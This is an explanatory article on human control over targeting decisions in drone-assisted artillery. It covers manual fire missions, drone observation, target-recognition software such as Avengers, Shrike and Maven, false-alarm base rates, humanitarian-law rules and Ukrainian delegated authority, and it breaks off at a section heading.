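# Human control over targeting decisions in drone-assisted artillery

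## Drone-assisted artillery and the people who decide to fire

Drone-assisted artillery is the use of small uncrewed aircraft to find targets for guns, rocket launchers and attack drones, and to watch where the shots land. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made it routine for both armies. Armies have since begun to add software that recognises objects in the drone's video, ranks them as targets and prepares the order to fire. Soldiers, lawyers and diplomats now argue over which steps in the decision to attack stay with people, what those people can know at the time, and how late they can change their minds.

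The targeting chain is the sequence from detecting an object to striking it and assessing the result. A fire mission is one order within that chain for artillery to fire at a given place, with the data needed to carry it out. People ran fire missions with maps, radios and arithmetic for decades before software took over any of the work, and armies today largely keep the roles established then.

### The fire mission by hand

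Gunners seldom see their targets, which may be behind a ridge or many kilometres away, so someone else has to observe for them. The US Army's *FM 6-30*, an observers' manual from the era of the AirLand Battle doctrine, calls the observer the "eyes" of the system, the fire direction centre its "brain" and the firing unit its "brawn".

*AI, drones help Soldiers speed up artillery missions* (Mueller, 2025), an article for the Pennsylvania National Guard, lists the observer's starting tools as a range finder, GPS, compass, map and protractor. The observer uses them to fix their own position and then the target's, identifies the target and the kind of fire it calls for, and radios all of this in a set form, sometimes while under attack. The fire direction centre converts the request into settings for the guns, and the gun crew applies them, loads and fires. The observer watches for the burst,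 judges where it fell relative to the chosen aiming point (a "spotting", in US Army usage) and sends a correction. The cycle repeats until the shells land where the observer wants them.

Before the first shot, someone with engagement authority, the power to order an attack on a target, has to approve the request. A commander either holds this authority or delegates it. Armies have long varied how tightly they control observers. Under FM 6-30, a company's fire support officer, the artillery lieutenant who advises the infantry commander, had three options. The officer could let a well-trained observer call on any available guns or mortars directly, tie the observer to one assigned unit and require permission to switch, or make every request pass through the officer's own headquarters, which was slowest and gave the most control. The officer listened to the radio calls in all three cases. The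 commander remained responsible whichever option was used. In the US Marine Corps' *Fire Support Planning*, a course text for new officers, the rifle company commander is ultimately responsible for coordinating fire support at that level. The US Army's *The Infantry Rifle Platoon and Squad* makes platoon and squad leaders legally and morally responsible for their subordinates' fires, and it treats a request for artillery as one of the ways a soldier attacks.

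This system is careful on paper, but practice could fall short of it. White, an Army captain who observed brigades at the US National Training Center, reported in *Clearance of Fires*, written in the 1990s, that most heavy brigades had no reliable procedure for clearing a target area before firing. In the method they used most, an officer in the command post looked at the situation map and pronounced the target clear if no sticky marker for a friendly unit sat at its grid reference. A human formally made the decision, but it depended on whether somebody had moved the markers when units moved. The check, as White described it, looked for friendly troops and did not cover civilians. Comparisons between software-assisted and unaided targeting should take this sort of practice into account as well as the manual.

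Two measures of accuracy matter here, target location error and dispersion. Target location error is the distance between a target's true position and its reported coordinates. FM 6-30 put the average at about 500 metres for an observer with map, compass and binoculars, no better than in the Second World War. Laser range finders and position-locating equipment reduced it considerably. Dispersion is the spread of impact points when the same gun fires repeatedly at the same aim point. It occurs even when the gun is perfectly aimed, because each propellant charge burns a little differently and the wind shifts between rounds.

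An observer can correct for location error, because a burst that falls 200 metres short shows how far to move the aim. No correction can remove dispersion, so a commander can only allow for it or choose a different weapon. None of these measures helps establish whether the object at the coordinates is what the observer thinks it is, so a battery can fire accurately and still hit a tractor that the observer mistook for a military target.

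### What drones changed

A drone lets an artillery observer see past ridges and treelines while staying under cover. Its crew can keep it over a target, see where the first shell bursts and send a correction at once, whereas an observer on the ground might lose sight of the target in the smoke. Some drones can also mark a target with a laser so that a guided shell steers towards it.

A drone's video can reach its crew, a battalion command post and a higher headquarters at the same time, so a commander who once had to rely on a radio report may now see the vehicle as well. More viewers do not provide more evidence, though, because they all see the same image from the same angle. If a tarpaulin hides what the vehicle is, none of them can tell from the video.

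Drones have also led people who never trained as artillery observers to do that job. An older US Army manual warned that requests from outside the artillery could need improvised arrangements for coordination, communication and clearance of fire. The warning was meant for cases like the occasional infantryman with a radio. A skilled drone pilot who has never called for artillery is in much the same position, and such pilots are now a common source of targets.

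The time between detecting a target and firing on it has varied widely. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026), a study for the London defence institute RUSI, recounts a case from 2022 in which Russian artillery, guided by a drone, hit a Ukrainian battery that was still setting up. Other Ukrainian soldiers recalled nearly three hours passing between detection and fire during the same months. These times are rough because they come from soldiers' recollections, mostly relayed by reporters. But they fit the wider finding that Russian targeting was inconsistent that year and depended heavily on how the Russians had found the target.

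Armies want to decide quickly whether to fire because targets can move. According to FM 6-30, slow adjustment of fire wastes ammunition and gives the enemy a chance to take cover or leave. The people in the chain are also targets, and a battery that waits to check its target again may give the enemy time to find it. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* reports that by August 2025 Russian forces were increasingly using drones to search systematically for Ukrainian artillery, drone pilots and command posts. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans quote Ukraine's artillery chief, Brigadier General Serhii Baranov, on finding Russian guns and destroying them before they open fire.

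Faster targeting decisions allow more attacks in quick succession and before better information about the target arrives, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. As a result, civilians may come under fire before anyone has discovered that they are there.

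Reconnaissance drones now direct loitering munitions as well as guns. A loitering munition is an attack drone that waits over an area before diving on a target, and Russia's Lancet is the best-documented example. In Kaushal and Cranny-Evans's account, a reconnaissance drone with about four hours' endurance finds the target and keeps it in view until the Lancet, which can fly for only about 40 minutes, arrives. The reconnaissance operator watches the strike and orders another if it fails. In other cases, crews have sent a Lancet out alone to find a target with its own camera. The Lancet is then both observer and weapon, and several of the people in an ordinary fire mission are no longer involved.

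Casualty figures reflect this shift. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite a figure of more than 70 per cent for artillery's share of Ukrainian losses in 2022. In 2026 the Kyiv Independent attributed around 80 per cent of all battlefield casualties to small explosive drones. Neither source concludes that artillery is obsolete, and Kaushal and Cranny-Evans argue that drones complement Russia's massed artillery without replacing it. *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reaches the same conclusion about Ukraine's artillery. Casualty counts also leave out much of what shelling does, such as keeping troops under cover and off the roads.

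### A vehicle beside a farmhouse

In a hypothetical case, a drone crew flying over farmland near the front sees a vehicle about 40 metres from a farmhouse. It is green, boxy and the size of an army truck, and trees hide part of it. Nobody is in view. A battery of 155 mm howitzers about 18 kilometres away is available to fire. The crew reports the vehicle to a fire support officer at the command post, who takes the report to the commander. In this version, no one has recognition software.

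| Person | What they know | What they do not know | How they can say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone crew | How the vehicle looks, live, and what has moved near it since the drone arrived | Who is in the house; what happened before they arrived | Report their doubts, or make no request |
| Fire support officer | The same video, the map of friendly troops, which guns are free | Anything about the vehicle that the camera misses | Hold the request, or ask for another pass |
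| Commander with engagement authority | The purpose of the operation, the standing orders, intelligence on the area | Whether that intelligence is still current | Refuse, wait, or choose another weapon |
| Fire direction centre | The coordinates, the description, the likely spread of shells at that range | Usually, whether the description is true | Reject data that look wrong or unsafe |
| Gun crew | Direction, elevation, shell and fuze | That there is a farmhouse at all | Halt firing when something is unsafe |

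Everyone in the table can stop the mission. *Check Firing and Cancel Check Firing*, a page from a training-simulator manual for naval gunfire, gives the simplest version of the rule, under which anyone who sees an unsafe situation can order the guns to stop, and firing resumes only when that person cancels the order. This works well against dangers the person can see, such as a faulty fuze, but the gun crew cannot see that the truck belongs to a dairy. People closer to the gun know less about the target, and the gun crew, who physically cause the explosion, know least. Only the drone crew, the officer and the commander know enough to object that the vehicle may be civilian, and the officer and commander depend on the drone crew's camera.

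With the map-and-compass observer's 500-metre error, the first shell could as plausibly land on the house or in several neighbouring fields as on the vehicle. A modern drone crew should do far better, but if their coordinates are 25 metres off in the direction of the house, the aim point is 15 metres from the wall, and dispersion scatters the shells around that point. The crew can correct their aim after seeing the first burst, but it may already have done harm.

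International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, sets three rules for an attack like this one. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian property, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack when the attacker should expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The third rule requires attackers to take feasible precautions, meaning practicable steps to verify the target, limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it proves unlawful. Blanchard and Bruun trace these rules to the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, chiefly Articles 48, 51, 52 and 57.

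For the vehicle beside the farmhouse, distinction depends on what the vehicle is, while proportionality depends on who is in the house and the military value of destroying one truck. Precautions might mean a second pass from the other side of the trees, if the drone has enough battery. These questions are not new to gunners. FM 6-30 required observers' teams to make sure that a target was lawful. It gave the example of a whole battalion of 155 mm howitzers firing shells that scatter small bomblets at one sniper or one armoured carrier in a crowded town, which would waste firepower and might also breach proportionality. Legal responsibility under the three rules differs along the chain, for example between the pilot and the commander.

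### Software that advises and weapons that choose

If the drone crew has recognition software, the software might draw a box around the vehicle on their screen and label it a military truck. A software alert like this, which flags a probable target to a person, is called an AI cue. The label may be wrong, but the error can harm the farmhouse only if the crew believes the label and passes it on, and the commander acts on it.

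Blanchard and Bruun compare decision-support systems with autonomous weapon systems. A decision-support system is software that informs a targeting decision by describing what is there, predicting what will happen or recommending what to do, but does not itself apply force. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. If a decision-support system mistakes a civilian for a combatant, the risk is indirect because a person has to accept the error and act on it. In an autonomous weapon, the same mistake leads directly to an attack unless something intervenes.

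A weapon can be autonomous without using artificial intelligence. Blanchard and Bruun note that some classifications include landmines, because a mine attacks whatever sets it off. Not every armed drone is autonomous, since a remote operator may control both targeting and the use of force entirely, as Anews explained in a November 2026 article on treaty talks in Geneva. According to the same article, the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when or where.

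With a human in the loop, the system attacks only after a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Such a weapon is still an autonomous weapon system, because it will go ahead if the person does nothing.

By these definitions, most of the software in drone-assisted artillery is decision support. Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases: setting the overall goals, identifying targets, executing the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons belong only to the execution phase. Decision-support systems are already used in identifying targets, in execution and in assessment, but they judge that help with setting goals is still more hoped for than real. In the farmhouse strike, software can label the vehicle, estimate its coordinates, suggest which battery should fire, compute the firing data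 and compare images of the field before and after. Each output goes to a person, or to a gun that a person still has to fire. An ordinary shell does not select a target, since it flies where the crew aimed the gun.

Project Shrike, which the Pennsylvania National Guard demonstrated in July 2025, is a working example. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed it with the US Army. It takes live video from a commercial drone, highlights and locates possible targets, and proposes a firing solution, which the operator accepts or rejects. Mueller reports that it lets soldiers call for fire in seconds instead of minutes. This claim comes from the Guard's own account of a demonstration and isn't backed by measured times, but a speedup is believable because the software removes the protractor work and much of the radio traffic. It also combines tasks that different people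 used to do. An observer located the target and a fire direction centre calculated the firing data, so two separate parties looked at each mission. Shrike's operator gets both results on one touchscreen.

The boundary is less firm in practice than in the definitions. With the same hardware, the US Patriot air-defence missile can run in a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected and selected, or in an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's category can depend on its configuration, rules of engagement and chain of command as much as on its design. They also describe experimental programmes that link decision-support software directly to fire control, so that the software can automatically cue a weapon for the user. In the farmhouse example, a loitering munition would raise the same difficulty.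 The operator selects the target if they pick out the truck and the onboard software only holds the aim during the dive, but the munition selects it if sent to search the area and attack any truck it recognises.

A decision-support system can come to function as an autonomous weapon without any technical change. Blanchard and Bruun warn that this happens when operators passively approve whatever the software recommends. The label "decision support" therefore specifies who must give the command to fire but not how much that person decides, which is where the dispute over the meaning of human control begins.

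*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) draws on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners to argue that people exercise control throughout the targeting process, and that they start selecting targets long before anyone uses a weapon. In NATO operations, political leaders approve broad sets of targets, and military staffs then develop, vet and rank the individual ones. Ekelhof gives an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of the work. Planned campaigns allow weeks for this process, while a battery answering a drone crew has only minutes. Yet the battery also acts on earlier choices. FM 6-30 told commanders to settle beforehand whether an observer should call for fire on a single enemy vehicle or wait for a platoon-sized formation. If the commander in the farmhouse case has already ruled that lone trucks are worth shelling, part of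 the decision to fire was made before the drone took off, and software that ranks targets by that ruling will apply it to every truck it finds.

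## Recognising a target in drone video

Recognition software receives drone video as a series of still images, or frames. A program called an object detector searches each frame for shapes and textures like those in the labelled pictures its developers trained it on. It proposes boxes around parts of the image and gives each one a class label, such as "truck", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Only boxes that score above a set threshold appear on the operator's screen as AI cues. If the threshold is 0.5, a box that scores 0.4 is not shown. The operator can still watch the raw video, but whoever set the threshold has already decided what score an object needs before the software points it out.

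*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) explains that blur, noise or fog changes how many objects a detector finds and how many false alarms it raises, even when its threshold stays the same.

Confidence scores can also mislead. In a well-calibrated detector, a score of 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance of being right, but calibration often fails when conditions differ from those in the training pictures, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of research on this problem. Military Times describes a 2021 case in which an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90 per cent. An operator who trusted those scores would have expected about one error in ten, when the actual rate was about three in four. The general who described the test attributed the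 failure to training on the wrong data.

The software usually cues the operator with a coloured box. The German newspaper Bild analysed strike footage from Ukraine's Azov corps in December 2025, and OSINTukraine's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control* summarises its findings. Green boxes mark possible targets, and purple boxes mark those the software has recognised. A box turns red once the operator approves an attack with the cursor.

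### Vezha, Avengers and Shrike

Vezha is the part of Ukraine's Delta battle-management system that collects live drone video, and Avengers is the recognition software that analyses it. James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the American assistance mission for Ukraine, describes the process in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. An operator might have thirty feeds on screen, chosen from a larger pool. Avengers scans the connected video in the background, mainly for vehicles and military equipment, and flashes an alert beside a feed when it detects a probable vehicle. The feed may belong to another crew. A person looks at the video, decides what the object is and publishes it to a shared map layer, where it appears with coordinates, time, imagery, source and the handle of the user who reported it.

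The reviewer chooses the published label. Andreasen's examples are "car", "howitzer" and "personnel", along with "friendly", "enemy" or "unknown", and he writes that the reviewer labels an object only "to the level the evidence supports". The reviewer can therefore publish a less specific label than a high-confidence cue suggests. Other people can add to the entry afterwards. A second crew may see the vehicle from another side, or an electronic warfare team may recognise a transmitter that a video analyst cannot. Anyone with access can also open the original image or message the person who posted it. This is an improvement on a radio report. However, Andreasen argues that the US Army should buy Delta, and he gives no count of how often reviewers reject a cue or publish a wrong label.

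The operator of Project Shrike, the American system introduced earlier, makes a different kind of decision, which is whether to accept the firing solution the system recommends. In the demonstration Mueller describes, the operator does not separately record what the object is. Accepting the recommendation therefore means accepting the identification, location and firing data together, and an operator who doubts only one of them has to recognise that doubt before accepting all three.

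Shrike calculates the target's location from telemetry, the data that a drone transmits about its own flight. Chad Hershberger, a software engineer on the project, told Mueller that manufacturers implement the telemetry standard differently, so the team validates the data from each type of drone and writes adapters where necessary. An error that the team missed would be hard to spot by eye, because the box on the screen could be on the vehicle while the coordinates were for a different place.

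Recognition models can also run without a reviewer. *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, states that a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and engaging a target. Yet a ministry release from August 2026, *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, lists two common uses for models trained on the Avengers data. In one, the operator picks the target and the drone steers itself at the end of its flight. In the other, an uncrewed system enters a designated area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". Both statements can be true if that logic includes a request for approval, but the release does not mention one. Andreasen reports that systems which search, select and attack by themselves are still uncommon.

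### Who produced the figures, and what they leave out

The best-known figures for Avengers come from the ministry that developed it. According to *Smart weapons*, the software detects 70 per cent of the enemy equipment shown in Vezha's video streams and takes 2.2 seconds to detect a single item. The ministry's August release gives the figure as 70 per cent of "all enemy targets", which could include infantry and aircraft. Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Defence Tech Ecosystem*, which the ministry also wrote, gives the time as "in as little as 2.2 seconds", which makes it a best case. The wording in *Smart weapons* is the safest because it limits the claim to equipment that the camera filmed, so a gun in a barn or outside the frame doesn't count as a miss.

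Janes, the defence publisher, and Andreasen both credit the 70 per cent figure to the ministry, so neither independently confirms it. The 2.2 seconds covers only detection, not the time a person spends checking the result. The ministry's releases do not describe the test behind either number, including which videos it used, in what weather, or who established what was in them.

The biggest omission is that the ministry gives no figure for false alarms. The 70 per cent is the share of real targets that the software finds, and software can reach a high share by marking too many objects. A program that drew a box around every vehicle would find all the Russian ones. To judge a cue, a reviewer also needs to know how many of the boxes are wrong.

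It does publish figures on volume. In September 2024 it reported that Avengers was detecting 12,000 items of enemy equipment a week, and by August 2026 the system was processing more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. These figures show heavy use, but they don't measure how much time reviewers spend on empty fields and civilian cars.

Less is public about Shrike. Mueller's article includes no detection rate, false-alarm rate or location error. Hershberger said the system needed further testing with Guard units.

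### How many cues are right

False alarms matter so much because most of what a drone films is not a target. Suppose a drone passes over 1,000 objects, 50 of which are military vehicles. The software correctly flags 35 of the military vehicles (70 per cent) and wrongly flags about 48 of the other 950 objects (5 per cent). The operator sees about 83 boxes, and only 42 per cent of them contain a military vehicle. The other 15 military vehicles have no box.

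The 5 per cent is invented for this example and is not an estimate for Avengers. Even this low rate produces many false cues, because it applies to a group nineteen times as large as the group of real targets. If *p* is the share of objects that are military vehicles, the share of cues that are correct is 0.7*p* ÷ (0.7*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)). This share changes sharply with *p*, even when the software stays the same.

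| Military vehicles among 1,000 objects | Correct cues | Missed vehicles | Wrong cues | Share of cues that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 3 | about 50 | 12% |
| 50 | 35 | 15 | about 48 | 42% |
| 200 | 140 | 60 | 40 | 78% |
| 500 | 350 | 150 | 25 | 93% |

On a road near the front that civilians have abandoned, half the vehicles might be military, and a reviewer could reasonably expect most of the software's cues to be right. Over farmland at harvest time, perhaps one vehicle in a hundred would be military, and seven cues in eight would be wrong. A crew that learned to trust the software on the road could trust it just as much over farmland, where the same green box is much weaker evidence that a vehicle is military.

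Developers can raise the share of correct cues more by cutting false alarms than by finding more targets. In the 50-vehicle case, raising the share of targets found from 70 to 90 per cent lifts the share of correct cues from 42 to 49 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 per cent instead lifts it to 79 per cent. The simplest way to cut false alarms is to raise the threshold, but this also makes the system miss some real targets. A unit under fire from a hidden gun will want a low threshold, even though a high one would be safer for a family living near the gun.

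*Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) shows how severe this trade-off can be. The study tested general-purpose detectors, which search for whatever a user names, on aerial images. One of them, OWLv2, raised 2.2 false alarms for every object it correctly found, so about 31 per cent of its detections were right. Grounding DINO and two other models raised far fewer false alarms but found less than 4 per cent of the objects. These are not military systems, and a detector trained for the task should do better. Still, if an army published only the share of targets found, OWLv2 would look like the best of the group because its false alarms would not be counted.

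False-alarm figures for military systems are rare. Most of the public ones concern Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone footage, and they come from a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were incorrect. Another review, *Point, click, destroy* (The Economist, 2026), adds that long after Maven was deployed in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, a search of 50 square kilometres would leave reviewers 500 false detections to dismiss. Calculating the share of detections that were correct would also require the number of correct detections in the same area.

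The worked example is too simple because it counts only objects that exist. A detector can also raise a false alarm over an empty field. Maven made errors of this kind early on, labelling clouds as flying school buses and rocks as buildings.

*Point, click, destroy* also reports evidence in the software's favour. As American forces were about to launch a drone strike, an analyst noticed a shepherd 40 seconds after he had walked into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, the software detected him in under a second. A cue can prompt an unlawful attack, but it can also prevent one if the developers trained the software to mark people who are not targets and the screen displays those marks.

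### Camouflage, snow and small objects

Camouflage can make military vehicles harder for a detector to recognise. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards both correct labels and well-fitted boxes, but isn't the percentage of vehicles found. The detector scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Foliage was the most effective disguise (54.1), followed by netting (60.4).

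The researchers then used an image generator to add camouflage to the vehicles in the training photographs, which raised the score for camouflaged vehicles to 69.9. Pasting plain black bars over the vehicles instead raised it to 62.6, so a large part of the gain came from training on partly hidden vehicles. Developers can therefore recover some of the performance lost to camouflage, but in this test they recovered less than half.

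These were close-up photographs from the ground, and the vehicles mostly remained easy to see. The detector mainly confused similar types, such as tanks and self-propelled howitzers. From a drone, the same branches might hide the whole vehicle.

In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on new military footage from France and Norway, including aerial video. The team was from the Dutch research institute TNO, Germany's Fraunhofer and several defence companies. None of the models had been trained on military data, and none reached an average precision of 30 per cent overall. On aerial views of objects that covered less area than a 32-by-32-pixel square, none passed 10 per cent under a stricter version of the score. Some of the errors that lowered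 the scores were harmless, such as a box that left out a tank's gun barrel. Extra training on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities raised the best aerial score from about 19 to 27 per cent.

Avengers probably does far better than an off-the-shelf model, so these results are a poor guide to its performance. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that military detectors still need training on military images, and the ministry has five million labelled battlefield frames, most of them from Delta. The tests do suggest what a unit risks if it flies a commercial drone high with a free detector.

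Cameras also limit recognition. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer's statement in May 2025 that the cameras on small first-person-view attack drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captured less than half of the targets because they were all camouflaged. Digital State UA, by contrast, credits Avengers with detecting camouflaged vehicles even in fog, snow or low light, but includes no test results. Matviyuk and the ministry may both be right about their own systems. They probably also counted differently, since a manufacturer who knows a gun is under the netting will count a miss that a test based on visible equipment leaves out.

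Changes of terrain have caused some of the largest recorded drops in accuracy. *Point, click, destroy* recounts that Maven models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In early 2022 the software was not ready for Ukraine's snow or for tanks, Manson said in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The Americans gathered new images and had the algorithms retrained, partly on images of the long Russian column outside Kyiv. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and that Military Times cites, put Maven's accuracy at roughly 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and at under 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Developers kept replacing these models, so the figures are now historical, but they still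 show that a success rate applies to the place and season in which it was measured. A unit that moves or fights into winter needs a new test.

Wrecks and decoys cause a different kind of error. Maven's algorithms struggled to recognise Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off, because they no longer looked like the tanks in the training pictures. A fresher wreck may still look like a working tank, so the software can correctly label it a tank and the battery can waste shells on it. A good decoy can cause the same waste because it matches the training pictures without being a weapon. Andreasen wants units to train against decoys, camouflage and conflicting classifications. The ministry's releases include no figures on how often Avengers mistakes a decoy for a real weapon.

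### Knowing what a vehicle is used for

For the vehicle beside the farmhouse, the most serious error is mistaking a civilian truck for a military one. Neither of the 2026 tests measured this. Stein and colleagues used only military vehicles. Liezenga and colleagues merged tanks, vans and cars into a single "vehicle" class and noted that a human operator would have to assess the threat. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) built a test set from combat drone videos. Its three classes are heavily armoured vehicles, lightly armoured or unarmoured military vehicles, and trucks, which are mostly military models. Software limited to these classes could label a dairy's truck "truck" or ignore it, but could not label it civilian.

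Better classes would solve only part of the problem, because an object's legal status depends on more than its appearance. Under Article 52 of the First Additional Protocol, an object can become a military objective through its use. A civilian van carrying mortar shells to the front may be a lawful target, while an old army truck that a farmer bought at auction is not one merely because of its appearance. A detector that identified both models perfectly in overhead video would still give the crew the wrong impression, because the van looks civilian and the truck looks military.

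Longer observation sometimes helps. A crew that watches soldiers unload ammunition learns how a site is being used, which no single frame would show. In other cases, the crew needs information that the video cannot provide. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, an American missile hit a school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to the UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times. The building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, and sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that the coordinates were based on outdated intelligence. The planners could locate the building precisely and still be wrong about its current use, even though the school had its own website.

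Judging people is harder still. Article 41 of the same protocol forbids attacks on fighters who have clearly expressed an intention to surrender, or whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. A detector might label all of them "infantry" or "personnel". A man lying still in a field may be dead, wounded, asleep, hiding or aiming a rifle, and at a distance he may occupy only a few dozen pixels. Raised hands are visible if the drone is close and the camera points the right way, but a soldier who surrenders by radio, or is too badly hurt to signal, makes no gesture for the camera to record. The confidence score does not help with these judgements, because a score of 0.95 for "person" means only that the software has probably found a person.

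In Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025), Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the US agency that took over much of Maven, expressed confidence in the agency's analysts and models. But he said that telling combatants from non-combatants takes "layers" of information and that analysts always look for corroboration. A drone crew may have only one camera and twenty minutes of battery for this, whereas an intelligence agency has satellites, intercepted signals and trained staff.

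If the software marks the farmhouse vehicle as a truck with a score of 0.83, the crew can fly around the trees for another view, wait to see who comes to the vehicle, or ask whether another unit has picked up military radio traffic from the spot. If none of that shows whose truck it is, the accurate label is "truck, unknown". A reviewer who publishes "enemy truck" instead hides the doubt from everyone who sees only the label, so the commander has less reason to ask for another pass.

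## From a confirmed target to an order to fire

Once a reviewer publishes a target to the shared map, other people can start planning an attack on it. They have to check whether the target is already on the map under another report and how urgent it is. They also have to find a gun that is in range, ready to fire and stocked with the right shells, and make sure that no friendly troops, aircraft or protected buildings are in the way. Approval and the firing data come last, as in a mission run by hand.

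Software now helps with almost every step. Units vary, but the Ukrainian and American systems typically divide the work like this:

| Step | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merging duplicate reports | Keeps sightings, images and times in one record | Decide whether two sightings show the same object |
| Ranking | Sorts and filters targets by type, place and time | Set the priorities and change them |
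| Matching a gun | Compares range, ammunition and readiness | Choose the weapon or accept a suggestion |
| Checking for friendly troops and aircraft | Displays reported positions and flights | Clear the area and settle conflicts |
| Checking for protected sites | Compares the target with stored lists and restricted areas | Write and update the lists, and look for what they omit |
| Approval | Displays the proposed mission | Approve, refuse or wait |
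| Firing data | Calculates the gun's settings | Check them, aim, load and fire |

### Checks that depend on someone's records

If two crews film the same truck from opposite sides, it may appear on the map as two trucks. Andreasen writes in his Modern War Institute article that Delta users can attach both sightings to one object and intelligence teams can correct the entry, but he still lists duplicate reports and out-of-date tracks among the problems that units should train for. Wrongly merging two sightings can do more harm than leaving a duplicate. If an analyst attaches the truck by the farmhouse to yesterday's sighting of an ammunition truck, everyone who opens the record will see an unidentified vehicle linked to earlier military use.

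Software is well suited to matching guns to targets because it can quickly compare ranges and stocks of shells. But the comparison needs current data from well outside the artillery. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the US 4th Infantry Division, explained in Army Times' *Early drops of new Army command software delight artillerists in drill* (2025) that a unit needs to know where its shells are as well as where the target is. An out-of-date ammunition count might waste a few minutes by sending the mission to an empty gun, but an out-of-date position for a friendly patrol could get the patrol killed.

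Live tracking should be a much better way to check for friendly troops than the sticky markers White saw in American command posts in the 1990s. A speaker in CEPA's *The Heart of War* who had shown Delta to British, Polish and Dutch officers credited such tools with "dramatically" reducing friendly fire. The speaker gave no figures, but the claim is plausible because friendly units report their own positions. Civilians do not, so they may be at the target even when the map shows no friendly troops nearby.

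Armies keep lists of places their forces must not attack, such as hospitals and schools, and draw restricted areas around some of them. Software can instantly check a target against these lists. The check works best for large, well-known sites and worst for ordinary homes such as farmhouses, which are unlikely to be on any list. Entries can also be years out of date.

### Delegated authority in Ukraine

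Delta grew out of artillery work. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* reports that Ukrainian volunteers began experimenting with reconnaissance drones in 2014 to improve artillery targeting and replace tools like binoculars. RealClearDefense (2026) reports that Delta now connects to gunnery systems, including TOPAZ, a Polish artillery fire-control system.

Two other Ukrainian programs work closer to the guns. According to xxtomcooperxx, in *….and now something entirely different…*, a Kropyva user marks an enemy position, and the program sends it to nearby artillery and helps several guns in different places fire at it together. Isegoria's *No Western artillery system is as capable* explains that a volunteer team developed GIS Arta and modelled it on the software Uber uses to match passengers with cars. The comparison fits the matching of guns to targets better than it fits the rest of a fire mission,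 which includes establishing whether the target is lawful.

These programs speed up fire missions partly because Ukrainian commanders have also changed who may approve them. Andreasen writes that commanders still set priorities, boundaries, restrictions and engagement authority, but that Ukrainian practice gives much of this authority to the lowest level able to act. The commander responsible for an area can attack a valid target there with whatever weapon is available. Higher headquarters can see the target and redirect the effort, but local commanders don't have to wait for permission. In his main example, the local commander has already delegated the authority to act by the time the vehicle appears.

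While one crew watches the vehicle, an analyst can refine its identification and a strike crew can check whether the vehicle is in range and there is time to attack. In an American headquarters, these jobs more often happen one after another. Working in parallel saves time, but a strike crew may be ready to fire before the analyst has finished, and someone then has to decide whether to wait.

Delegation can help human control because a local commander can message the drone crew and ask whether the truck has moved or whether anyone has come out of the house, while a distant headquarters might have only a summary. The disadvantage is that fewer people outside the immediate fight look at the target before the attack. The local commander may also be under fire from the gun the crew thinks it has found, and so have a strong reason to approve quickly.

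Andreasen's evidence for the military effect of the Ukrainian arrangement comes from an exercise in Germany, where a platoon-sized Ukrainian element stopped an American armoured brigade. The Ukrainians had Delta, delegated authority and better-practised drone crews, so the result does not isolate the effect of any one of them. It also does not measure how often they picked the right target. Andreasen proposes a better test, which is to measure the time from detection to a *correct* engagement decision.

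### The American chain and its new software

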